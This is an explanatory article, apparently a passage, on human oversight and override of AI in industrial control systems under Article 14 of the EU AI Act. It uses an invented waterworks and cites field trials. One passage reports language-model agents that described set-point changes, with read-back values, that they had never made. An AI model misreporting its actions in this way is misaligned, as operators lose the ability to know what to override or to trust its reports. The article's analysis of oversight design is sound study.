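# Human override of AI in industrial control: offline manual takeover and Article 14 of the EU AI Act

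## Where AI sits in an industrial control system

An industrial control system is the set of sensors, computers and machinery that keeps a physical process, such as water treatment or a production line, at the conditions its operators want. For decades these systems followed rules that engineers wrote. Some plants now let AI models choose part of what the machinery does. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk AI system (one under the Act's strictest product requirements), override its outputs and stop it. The Article doesn't mention networks. Whether it still calls for an offline manual takeover, in which a person takes control from the AI while the connection is down, depends a good deal on what the AI can command, where it runs and which parts of the plant keep working without it.

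### The control loop and the safety system beside it

The basic unit of an industrial control system is the control loop. NIST, the US standards institute, describes it in its 2023 guide to the security of operational technology, meaning computers that act on physical equipment. A sensor measures something, such as the chlorine in a pipe, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, switch or pump motor, makes the correction. The process responds, the sensor takes a new reading, and the loop repeats.

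The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer close to the equipment. *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that most PLCs in service work in a scan cycle, in which the PLC reads its inputs, runs its program, writes its outputs and starts over. Engineers write and tune that program before production begins, and it hardly changes afterwards. An engineer can therefore work out in advance what a PLC will do with a given set of readings, which is much harder with a trained model.

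Operators monitor the process through a human-machine interface (HMI), which consists of the screens, buttons and switches in the control room or beside the machine. They can use it to change a set point, and the PLC then adjusts the process to reach it. They can also put a loop into manual mode, which stops the automatic correction and lets a person decide how far the valve opens.

Control loops can also be layered, with the output of a slow loop serving as the set point of a faster one. NIST gives cycle times that range from milliseconds to minutes. In a waterworks, a supervisory loop might determine how much water to pump over the next hour, while a loop below it keeps each pump at its required speed. AI tends to be used at the slower, upper level, where a late or odd output does less immediate damage.

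Processes that can injure people often also have a safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and valves or switches. When a measurement crosses a preset limit, the system brings the process to a safe state, in which the risk of harm is acceptably low and stays so. Plants often keep this system independent of the ordinary control system so that protection still works if the control system fails. Older designs had no data connection to the rest of the plant, but some newer products combine control and safety functions.

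The usual advice is to keep AI away from the safety instrumented system. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, write in joint guidance with seven other agencies that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for industrial plants. *OperAItor* (2026), which puts a language-model agent in charge of a simulated chemical process, takes the same approach. The agent can change the targets of eight control loops, but it has no command that alters a protection threshold or bypasses the safety instrumented system.

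A human override is still useful because a safety instrumented system acts only when a reading reaches a set limit. A system set to trip on too much chlorine, for example, will not act if the level stays too low all afternoon.

### What the AI commands

In a hypothetical waterworks, a model in a remote cloud receives the plant's readings and, every minute, returns pump speeds and a chlorine dose. A PLC at the works applies these settings, and one operator monitors the plant from the HMI. The AI here sets targets that a conventional controller follows, but the same model could be given less control or more.

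With less power, the model would only advise. It would propose a new dose on the screen, and nothing in the plant would change until the operator entered the number. The operator could override the model by ignoring it. Many of the plant-floor uses that CISA and ASD's ACSC list are advisory, such as detecting early signs of equipment trouble, predicting maintenance and making recommendations to the control room. If the connection fails, the operator loses a suggestion and the process runs as before. The difficulty is mostly human, since an operator needs some independent grounds for disagreeing with the model.

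Where the AI sets targets, an operator who changes a value also has to keep the AI from changing it back. A model that writes every minute will overwrite the operator's chlorine dose at the next cycle unless something blocks it. The HMI therefore needs both a field for the new value and a way to block the model from writing to that set point.

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, built something close to this at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. They let language-model agents change set points on a real air-handling plant of the kind used to keep industrial dry rooms dry. A PLC runs the plant, and several research groups use it daily. Every command had to pass a layer of ordinary software that checked, among other things, whether a person had recently written to the plant. The agents brought the humidity or temperature into the target band in 12 of 14 runs. The layer refused 25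 of the 61 commands that reached it: 15 named a set point that the run did not allow, 9 exceeded a limit on cumulative change, and 1 was too large a step. Nobody wrote to the plant during any of the runs, so they did not test the check that gives people priority.

In at least four runs of the same trial, the agents reported set-point changes that they had not made. One agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while its messages described five changes, four of them with read-back values. An operator who relied on those messages would not have known what there was to override, so the HMI has to show the values the PLC actually holds.

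A large advantage of target-setting for takeover is that a working controller remains underneath the AI. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a heating network at a research factory in Darmstadt. Every 180 seconds, a model trained by trial and error chooses which heat sources to run, at which of two temperature settings, and whether to charge or discharge a storage tank. Its choices overwrite the standard rules in the programmable logic controller (PLC), but the PLC's local control still operates the pumps and valves. If the temperature in the buffer tank leaves its permitted range (45 to 85 °C during production), the standard rules take over until it is back in range, and then the model resumes.

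When the AI drives the actuator directly, its output is the valve position or motor command, with no set point in between and much less automatic control beneath it. A person who overrides the AI takes over the actuator, and then that person, someone else or another controller must regulate the process at the model's pace. A person can do this by hand for a large, slow tank, but not for a fast process, where the only options are a fallback controller or a stop.

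Liu and colleagues consider direct real-time control by AI "fraught with risk". They prefer to have the AI write the control program and a conventional controller run it. In that arrangement, a human would override a change to the program. Their demonstration is small and uses coloured lights in place of the conveyor motor, the sensor and the robot arm.

Companies claim to have gone further. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced in October that several AI agents "directly and autonomously" control the removal of acid gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The company trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system to keep its safety functions. It reports early results of 10 to 15% lower use of steam and of amine, the liquid that absorbs the acid gas, and a significant drop in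 manual intervention by operators. Yokogawa does not specify in the announcement whether the agents set valve positions or the targets of existing control loops, which determines what an operator at Fadhili could take back.

The same issue can arise in a product as well as a plant. In another invented example, a mobile warehouse robot has an on-board model that turns camera images into commands for the wheel motors many times a second, so no one can correct the commands one by one. A worker can press the stop button or steer the robot with a hand-held controller. A separate circuit cuts the drive when a laser scanner detects a person too close. Its role is roughly that of the safety instrumented system in a plant.

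The AI's degree of control can also change over the life of one system. *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (2026) describes a design for Jordan's leaking water networks that starts with monitoring and alerts, moves on to recommendations that an operator must approve, and ends with autonomous control under human oversight. An HMI that is adequate for rejecting recommendations will not be adequate for autonomous control.

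### Where the model runs

The model in the invented waterworks runs in a remote cloud, receiving readings and returning settings over the internet. If the link fails, no new settings arrive, and the PLC does whatever its programmers chose, which may be to hold the last values it received. Pump speeds that suited 3 a.m. can be badly wrong by 7 a.m. Cloud hosting also adds delay, and CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that AI may miss the strict timing that some plants need. The operator's own controls may also depend on the link. If the only button that shuts the model out is on a web page in the same cloud, the operator can't use it when the link is down.

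An AI system that runs entirely on a server in the plant doesn't depend on the internet, but it still depends on the plant's own network. Software on a plant server can also call a model hosted far away. The assistant that Joo and Kim tested runs on a server beside the equipment, but one of the two models they used for the live runs was GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed commercial model that its maker presumably hosts elsewhere.

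The warehouse robot runs its model on board. Some modern PLCs also run small pre-trained models for jobs such as spotting anomalies or balancing loads. These models need no network to operate, though CISA and ASD's ACSC caution that some industrial devices with built-in AI may require an internet connection to function. A lost connection cuts off a cloud model, but the robot keeps driving, and a supervisor whose stop command travels over the warehouse Wi-Fi can no longer reach it.

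### Approving each action, or watching

The remaining difference is what the person does during normal operation. A *human in the loop* must approve each action before it takes effect, while a *human on the loop* watches the system act by itself and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the human in the loop to a gate, because no decision is made without that person's contribution. They compare the human on the loop to a switch, because the process runs by default and the person can redirect it. They count a compulsory sign-off as a gate even if it has become routine.

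The operator of the invented waterworks is on the loop. An operator in the loop would have to approve a new chlorine dose every minute, or 1,440 times a day, and it is hard to believe that anyone would read them all. The two arrangements also fail differently if the operator's screen goes dead. An AI that needs approval can make no further changes, which is safe only if the process can do without them, whereas an AI that acts unless overridden carries on with nobody in a position to correct it.

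One person can hold both roles. The waterworks might let the model make small changes in dose freely and require approval for large ones. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm lane changes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. People can only set limits on the braking beforehand. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, sort infrastructure tasks similarly. They would have a person watch over steady operation and approve high-consequence steps such as restoring service after an outage, and leave millisecond balancing of a power grid to the machine. Their scheme is based on the literature and ISO's technical documents, not on trials in plants, but it fits the timing of the processes well enough.

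### A working AI waterworks

The invented waterworks closely resembles a real one in South Korea, the Hwaseong treatment plant, which the state water company K-water has run with AI since 2022. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes how operators used to test the raw water in the plant's laboratory, look up a reference table and set the chemical dose by hand. They needed more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the water. Now models analyse the readings every one to five minutes. They sort the raw water into ten types and predict the right dose of coagulant, the chemical that makes dirt clump together and sink. Other models determine the chlorine rate, the openings of the inlet valves and the combination of pumps.

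K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* describes a system in which sensors send data to the plant's supervisory software, and the AI uses it to calculate control values and operate the equipment, down to turning pumps on and off. A single plant can therefore mix the arrangements. When the AI sets a chlorine rate, it gives the dosing equipment a target to meet, but when it sets a valve opening or starts a pump, it comes close to driving the actuator itself.

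Shin lists 43 K-water plants as part of the programme, but *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from the infrastructure certification scheme Blue Dot Network, gives the savings from expansion to 43 plants only as a projection. The case study also says the system ended reliance on manual intervention in crises such as muddy water after heavy rain. A summary by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government describes human involvement in the chemical dosing as minimal, but it counts 25 employees at Hwaseong, who work in two shifts with teams of four.

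## What Article 14 requires

In the invented waterworks, one company is the provider because it developed the dosing model and sells it under its own name. The water utility that uses the model is the deployer. Article 14 places its duties on the provider, although the person who has to step in at 3 a.m. works for the utility. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, and that month's amendments did not change the Article's wording. The discussion below assumes that the dosing model counts as a high-risk AI system.

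### Paragraphs 1 and 2: design and aim

Under paragraph 1, providers must design and develop the system, including with appropriate human-machine interface tools, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The waterworks model writes new settings every minute, so it is in use through the night and the weekend. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, analysed the nearly final text of early 2024. They point out that most oversight measures are technical or organisational, so the provider has to plan them long before anyone uses the system.

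Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Parliament wanted to add the environment, but Griesel and Matschak report that the negotiators did not accept this. The aim clearly covers a chlorine dose that endangers customers, but not a discharge that only kills fish downstream, though other laws may apply to the discharge.

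The relevant risks are those that arise when people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the definitions reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use that the provider describes in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. If the brochure for the dosing model advertises unattended running at night, the oversight measures have to suit a plant with nobody in the control room. Foreseeable misuse might include an operator leaving the model on during a flood when the instructions exclude flood water.

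### Paragraph 3: built in, or left to the plant

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In each case, it must identify the measures before it sells the system or puts it into service.

In the waterworks, the provider could build in a button that stops the model from sending settings, and an alarm for readings unlike anything in the training data. It could leave the utility to put a trained person on every shift and test the chlorine by hand every few hours. The block that stops the model from overwriting an operator's dose belongs in the PLC, which the utility owns and the provider may never have seen. The provider can specify the block, but the utility has to program it.

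Griesel and Matschak see a general weakness here, because a provider that chooses the wrong measures or builds them badly directly limits what the deployer can oversee. The instructions for use are the main link between provider and deployer. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists their minimum contents, which include the human oversight measures and the hardware the system needs. The provider must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect the system's accuracy or robustness, or create risks to health and safety. For the waterworks, the instructions should therefore specify the write-block and the equipment it runs on, and warn of conditions that make the model unreliable, such as very muddy water. A lost connection is another obvious condition to include.

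### Paragraph 4: five abilities

Paragraph 4 sets out what the system must enable the designated persons to do. These are the people the deployer assigns to oversee it, which at the waterworks is the operator on shift.

Under point (a), the operator must be able to properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and to monitor it so that they can detect and deal with anomalies. The Commission's first draft required full understanding, Parliament proposed sufficient understanding, and Griesel and Matschak find the agreed wording closer to Parliament's. The operator therefore doesn't need to know how the model calculates a dose, but does need to know, for instance, that it has never been given data on water from the reserve reservoir. They also need a chlorine reading that reaches them independently of the model.

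*Awareness of automation bias (b).* The operator must be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. The provision applies in particular to systems that give information or recommendations, so it matters most if the waterworks model only proposes doses. A provider could put a warning in the manual, and could also have the screen show the latest laboratory result before the proposed dose so that the operator forms a view first.

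*Interpretation (c).* A "1.2" on the screen is of little use unless the operator knows whether it is the model's recommended dose, the PLC's set point or the chlorine measured in the water. The provider must take into account the interpretation tools and methods available. Griesel and Matschak doubt that an explanation only a machine can read would be enough, and they find it unclear whether the tools must be state of the art.

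*Override (d).* In any particular situation, the operator must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. At the waterworks, that could mean running tonight's dosing on the PLC's own rule, ignoring a proposed dose, entering a different one or restoring the previous one. "In any particular situation" is broad, so an override that covers the pumps but not the chlorine, or that needs a password only the day manager has, fits the requirement badly.

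*Intervention and stopping (e).* The operator must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button "or a similar procedure" that lets it halt in a safe state. A waterworks operator can easily disconnect the model, but the chlorine pump may then keep running at its last setting, so the stop is safe only if something or someone else controls the dose.

Griesel and Matschak illustrate the reference to a safe state with an AI system that monitors a patient's vital signs during an operation, where switching it off could be fatal. Parliament also wanted an exception for cases in which human interference would increase the risk or harm performance. Griesel and Matschak regret that the final text leaves it out. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) objects that such stop requirements rarely settle who may stop a system and when, what counts as a safe state, or who is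 accountable if nobody acts in time.

### The deployer's part

Even a good override is of little use if the control room is badly staffed. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of the deployer, in this case the utility. The utility must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think that even correct use may present a risk as the Act defines it. Within those limits, it can organise its staff and resources as it likes.

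Operators' authority to override the AI is easy to overlook in a plant. A night operator who has to phone a manager before shutting out the model isn't free to use the override button, even if it works. Universiteit Leiden (2026) describes a chapter by Melanie Fink that makes authority one of three markers of effective oversight, along with the overseer's understanding of the system and their work environment. A provider can do a lot to improve understanding, but the deployer largely controls authority and the work environment.

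The deployer's duties are also fairly limited. Parliament proposed that deployers implement oversight themselves in accordance with Article 14, to the extent that they control the system, but Griesel and Matschak report that this proposal failed in the negotiations. They add that the Act doesn't specify how many qualified people a deployer needs or whether it may assign oversight to outsiders. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly criticizes the monitoring duty as amounting to passive observation and suspension, and says the duty to follow instructions doesn't clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms. If the provider describes the write-block vaguely, the utility might therefore have no clear duty to program it.

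### Fallbacks, and limits the AI cannot remove

Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Technical and organisational measures are compulsory, but the choice of measures is open. Providers *may* achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which *may* include backup or fail-safe plans.

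A fallback controller in the waterworks PLC, which doses chlorine in proportion to water flow, would be a plan of that kind. It could keep the water safe without anyone touching it, which makes it useful for resilience and for a safe stop, but it doesn't give the operator an override. If it starts only when the PLC detects a fault, the operator can't start it when the model's output is wrong but looks normal.

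According to Recital 73, oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has built-in operational constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself", that it responds to the human operator, and that the people who oversee it have the competence, training and authority they need. Recitals explain an EU law and help courts interpret it, but they don't create duties of their own.

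At the waterworks, the first of these guarantees could be a maximum and minimum dose stored in PLC memory that the model cannot write to. The same limits in the provider's cloud software would be weaker if the model, or an agent built around it, could change the software's settings. The write-block also needs to be protected from changes by the model.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues for treating limits that people set in advance as a form of oversight compatible with Article 14(4). Such limits suit processes too fast for anyone to correct in real time. However, the paper treats them as a complement to live intervention, and recital 73 calls for both built-in constraints and a system that responds to the operator. At the waterworks, a dose limit would be a poor substitute for an override, because the operator has time to act and a dose can be within the limits but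 wrong for that day's water.

### What the qualifiers let a provider argue

Article 14 contains several expressions that a provider could use to justify doing less.

**"Effectively"** is the least helpful word to the provider because it raises the standard. A provider could still argue that it only requires the design to make effective oversight possible, not the operator to achieve it. The provider could also point out that effectiveness is hard to measure. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts it with documentation and cybersecurity, for which authorities can define standards and quality thresholds. This makes an inspector's work harder, but effectiveness remains part of the legal requirement.

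**"As appropriate and proportionate"** applies to all five abilities in paragraph 4. The waterworks provider could use the phrase to argue that a model that only schedules tank cleaning needs a simpler screen than one that doses chlorine. The warehouse robot's provider could argue that a stop button is enough for a machine that fast. Griesel and Matschak note that the Act doesn't explain either adjective. They still expect little room for leniency, because Article 14 applies only to systems the law already treats as high-risk.

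The drafting history counts against a broad use of this phrase. According to Griesel and Matschak, Parliament wanted paragraph 1 to say that people could oversee a system effectively "as proportionate to the risks". The negotiators moved proportionality to paragraphs 3 and 4 and left "effectively" unqualified in paragraph 1. This suggests that proportionality affects the choice of measures and the extent of each ability, but that the oversight as a whole must still be effective.

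**"When technically feasible"** applies only to measures that the provider builds in. The provider of a cloud model can fairly argue that it cannot build a hand-operated valve into a customer's pipework, but it would still have to consider the valve as a measure for the deployer. The phrase also does not cover expense, so a provider that could build in a measure but finds it expensive has to make that argument under proportionality.

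Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be **"commensurate with the risks"**, the system's level of autonomy and its context of use. The waterworks' safety instrumented system stops an overdose of chlorine but doesn't act on too little. It is therefore a weak reason for the provider to give the operator fewer means of oversight, since paragraph 2 gives special weight to risks that persist despite other safeguards. The Article also has no provision for exchanging more testing for less oversight, although the Commission's expert group on AI accepted that kind of trade in its ethics guidelines, which preceded the Act.

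In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), Teichmann proposes interpreting the Act's risk duties through a principle plant engineers already know from industrial safety, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". On this reading, a provider must keep reducing risk until the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. A provider that rejected a second stop control as too expensive would therefore have to show that the expense far outweighed the benefit, not just that it was slightly greater. The principle is not in the Act, and a court might apply a milder test.

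### What the text does not contain

Article 14 doesn't mention networks, connections, offline operation or manual controls. The closest it comes to manual controls is the "human-machine interface tools" in paragraph 1 and the stop button in paragraph 4. It sets no response time for the person or the system. It gives people power over the AI system and its output, but doesn't state that anyone must be able to run the process by hand afterwards.

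Griesel and Matschak found no specific tools in the drafts and no indication of whether oversight must take place in real time. They consider the lack of rules on frequency and scope a missed opportunity. Paragraph 5 is more precise about remote biometric identification, requiring at least two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it. Article 14 has no similar rule for industrial plants, so anyone who claims that it requires an offline override has to derive that duty from its general wording. This omission doesn't prove that the legislators rejected such an override, since a general rule for everything from exam marking to water supply could hardly list each industry's controls.

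The EU institutions' data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that overly simple assumptions about how oversight works can leave the duties of providers and deployers unclear. A provider and a plant operator may each believe the other has taken care of the override.

### Supplying abilities or achieving oversight

What the general wording requires depends on whether the provider must supply certain capabilities or ensure effective oversight. Much of the wording supports the capability reading. People must be *able* to oversee the system, and the provider must deliver it so that they are *enabled* to do five things. Even the provision on risk reduction only sets out what oversight "shall aim" to do. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarizes this reading as requiring that a human be able to override, but not that one be present. On this reading, the waterworks provider has met its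 obligation once the functions exist and the instructions explain them, and the utility is responsible for staffing.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider is responsible for whether operators actually become aware of automation bias, as well as for enabling that awareness. The best reason to limit the duty to enabling awareness is that a provider can't control an operator's tiredness or workload. Laux and Ruschemeier answer that Article 14 makes effectiveness the legal standard, and that the requirement becomes meaningless if nobody assesses whether the measures work. They would also read the deployer's duty to provide training and support in light of Article 14, so that each company is responsible for the factors it controls.

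Baum and Laux reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They say statutory oversight requires a person to be in the right place to correct a system and to have the preparation and capacity to do it, and that a person can meet the first requirement without the second. Laux co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent support.

The effectiveness reading is harder to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a provider's breach could lead to a substantial fine, but a single bad decision rarely proves automation bias. They expect courts to rely on experts, who might examine the time stamps of an operator's decisions for signs of inattention. Overrides are easier to test, because anyone can watch an operator try to shut out the model and see whether the chlorine dose changes.

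Neither reading is convincing at its extreme. A provider can't guarantee that the utility's operator will be awake, which is a good reason for the Act to make the deployer responsible for staffing. But an override that exists only in the manual doesn't enable anyone to intervene. Suppose the waterworks override is four menus deep and takes a trained operator six minutes to find, but badly treated water leaves the works after five. Oversight would be ineffective even though the system has every function in paragraph 4.

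A defender of the capability reading could accept that result by insisting that "able" means able in practice. The disagreement would then be about whether the provider has to check this. Given the word "effectively", it is hard to see how the provider could avoid checking, at least for the kind of operator and working conditions that its own instructions describe.

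## Which industrial AI the duty covers, and from when

Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems, and it is hard to tell whether the dosing model in the invented waterworks is one. An AI system can qualify as high-risk by being part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, or by serving one of the purposes in Annex III of the AI Act. As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone under either route. The first providers will have to comply in December 2027, and since the July 2026 amendments, the article will not apply directly to machinery.

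### Products and infrastructure

The product route, in Article 6(1), has two conditions. The AI system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. That law must also require a third party to assess the product before it goes on sale. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards, which are European standards that give a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), put out for comment in May, still classify the AI system as high-risk when the manufacturer takes this option. They do the same when the AI is supplied as a remote service, so moving a lift's door-control model to the cloud doesn't free it from Article 14.

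Under Article 6(2) and point 2 of Annex III, the infrastructure route covers AI systems that providers intend as safety components for running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. The European Commission reads the gas and electricity entries as excluding oil, hydrogen and the nuclear parts of nuclear power stations. The list is exhaustive and omits much of industry, with no separate entry for chemical plants, steelworks or food factories. An AI system that runs a chemical reactor therefore comes under Article 14 only through the product route, for example as a safety component of pressure equipment.

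Article 6(3) also exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, expects this exemption to matter little for infrastructure, since a system that directly protects a waterworks or a power grid does more than preparatory work.

### Dates, and designs already on sale

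The Act originally set start dates of August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed both dates, largely because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. It also postponed the deployer's duties in Article 26.

| AI system | Where the oversight duty comes from | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component of critical infrastructure (Annex III, point 2) | Article 14 | From 2 December 2027 |
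| AI in lifts, pressure equipment and other products in Section A of Annex I | Article 14 | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | New requirements in the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Infrastructure or Section A design already on the market on its start date | Article 14, but only after a significant design change | When the change occurs |
| The same, if intended for public authorities | Article 14, even without a design change | By 2 August 2030 |

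The grace period for existing designs also covers units sold after the deadline. If the waterworks provider lawfully sells one copy of its dosing model in November 2027, recital 39 of the amending regulation lets it keep selling the same type and model for years without meeting Article 14, provided the design stays the same. The AI Act would not prevent it from selling the model to a utility in 2032 with no override. Providers therefore have a reason to put a first unit on the market before the deadline.

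A significant change in design ends the exemption. Turning a model that recommends doses into one that sets them would surely count. Yearly retraining on new readings is a less clear case, and the amending regulation gives no threshold. AI models tend to need updates more often than PLC programs, so the exemption may end sooner in practice than the wording suggests.

The rule for public authorities could matter a great deal in the water sector, where towns own many of the waterworks. If a town-owned water company counts as a public authority, an older dosing model intended for it must comply by August 2030. If it doesn't, its operators may never get an Article 14 override unless someone changes the model's design.

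### What happened to machinery

Annex I lists product laws in two sections. The AI Act's requirements, including Article 14, apply directly to high-risk AI in products under Section A. For products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft, only the classification rule and a few other articles apply, and sector law has to set the other requirements. Machinery was in Section A until July 2026, when the European Union moved it to Section B. The hypothetical warehouse robot may still contain a high-risk AI system, but Article 14 will not bind its maker.

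Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it makes under powers from Parliament and the Council. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, and give a consistent level of protection. They must also reflect the Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council each have at least two months to object, so the Commission needs to finish well before then.

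Machine makers still have duties in the meantime. The old Machinery Directive applies until 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces it. The new regulation's essential health and safety requirements will bind the robot's maker from that date, with or without the delegated acts. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, explains that the regulation already addresses software, autonomous systems and AI. The maker may also rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards to show that its AI conforms. That is little help so far, because only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

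The main argument for the move is that it avoids double regulation. A machine with an anti-collision device or a camera system that detects people could have fallen under both laws. EUROGIP expects that, in principle, the manufacturer of such a machine will no longer need separate conformity assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. Rules written for machines could also be better than Article 14, because they could specify how fast a robot must respond to a stop command or which controls must still work when the warehouse Wi-Fi fails, which Article 14 does not.

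The double-regulation argument is weaker than it sounds, though, because the AI Act already let manufacturers include AI-specific risks in the risk and quality management that product law requires of them. Two months before the move, the European Commission wrote in its draft guidelines that these arrangements allowed manufacturers to comply with both laws within a single framework and avoid duplication. If the Commission was right, the move mostly spared manufacturers from having to use these arrangements.

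The case against is that the legislators left much open. EUROGIP accepts that they meant to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but cautions that the result will depend on what the delegated acts contain and how they adapt the requirements to machines. "Reflected" is a looser word than "applied", so a later text could keep the stop button but drop the operator's right to disregard or reverse an output. The amending regulation does not restore Article 14 for machinery if the Commission misses its deadline.

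The delegated acts do not have to reflect Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act. The robot's maker may therefore have to supply a good override while the warehouse has no duty under the AI Act to put anyone in charge of it. Workplace safety law may give the people who work beside the robot some of the protection that waterworks staff could get from the AI Act.

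Eleven product laws remain in Section A. Those that matter most to industry cover lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances, cableways and equipment for explosive atmospheres. The European Commission gives examples of AI safety components in several of these products: a system that times a lift's doors and detects obstacles, one that monitors gas concentrations and starts a shutdown, and one that predicts a runaway rise in pressure and triggers protective measures. Article 14 will apply to such components from August 2028 if the product also meets the third-party condition.

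Even for these products, Article 14 may not apply in full. A new paragraph in Article 2 lets the Commission limit specific requirements, including human oversight, where a Section A law gives equal or better protection. The Commission must adopt the details by 2 August 2027, and the limits must not lower the overall level of protection. A lift maker's override duty could then come from lift law instead of Article 14.

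### What counts as a safety component

Both routes depend on the term "safety component", which Article 3(14) defines with two alternative tests. A component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The July amendments kept both tests and clarified that a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks. The provider determines that purpose, so it has a good deal of control over the first test, but much less over the second, which depends on what happens in the plant when the AI fails or malfunctions.

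Under the new Article 6(1a), a system is not a safety component if people use it solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as performance optimisation, automation or convenience. Under the new Article 6(1b), it still counts as one if its failure would endanger health and safety. Paragraph 1b doesn't mention property, so an energy-saving model whose failure could wreck a pump but not hurt anyone may not count as a safety component.

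The European Commission uses a household gas appliance to illustrate the failure test for products. An AI system that tunes the burner for efficiency is a safety component, even though it has no safety purpose, if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. An AI system that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because the worst outcome is a cold house or a higher bill. The danger must be more than theoretical in the particular product.

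For infrastructure, however, the guidelines leave out the failure test. The European Commission would accept an AI system as a safety component only if it performs one of six protective functions, such as detecting dangerous situations, preventing or limiting harm, or supervising another safety system. Its examples show that whether a system qualifies then depends heavily on how the provider describes it.

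An AI system that serves as a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network is high-risk, although it sends no commands. An operator can override it only by disregarding its reading, and needs a second gauge to do that sensibly.

Predictive maintenance is harder to classify. One of the six functions is detecting worn parts that may directly lead to physical harm if left unattended. Yet the Commission treats maintenance tools for roads and gas pipelines as outside the high-risk class because other safeguards keep working without them. The classification seems to depend on how heavily the infrastructure relies on the prediction. The case for classing a waterworks' predictive AI as high-risk would be stronger if its forecasts replaced fixed inspections than if the waterworks kept both.

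The power grid examples are the hardest to reconcile. The Commission counts a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to monitor and support decisions about critical functions such as load distribution, stability and shutdown. It excludes a system that detects such anomalies so that a human operator can check them, because that system only enriches the operator's decision-making. It also excludes a system that warns the control centre of a coming outage, even though the operator may respond by switching loads, which is a decision about load distribution.

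The human check can't explain the difference, because the Commission says elsewhere in the same guidelines that human involvement does not alter whether a system's purpose falls within Annex III. A better explanation is that the high-risk detector informs decisions about critical functions as they arise, while part of the excluded example concerns later improvements to the grid, but this doesn't account for the outage warning. A provider could probably move its detector from one class to the other by rewriting the instructions and the sales brochure, since these establish the intended purpose.

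The examples may still change. The European Commission first invited comments until 23 June 2026, and its page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* later gave the closing date as 23 July. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says that there is no formal timetable for adoption and that the guidelines will remain non-binding even when final. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December, and its *Critical Infrastructure* page, which lists the same examples, still refers to a draft. A final version would also have to account for paragraph 1b and the machinery move, which both became law after the draft appeared.

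### The waterworks

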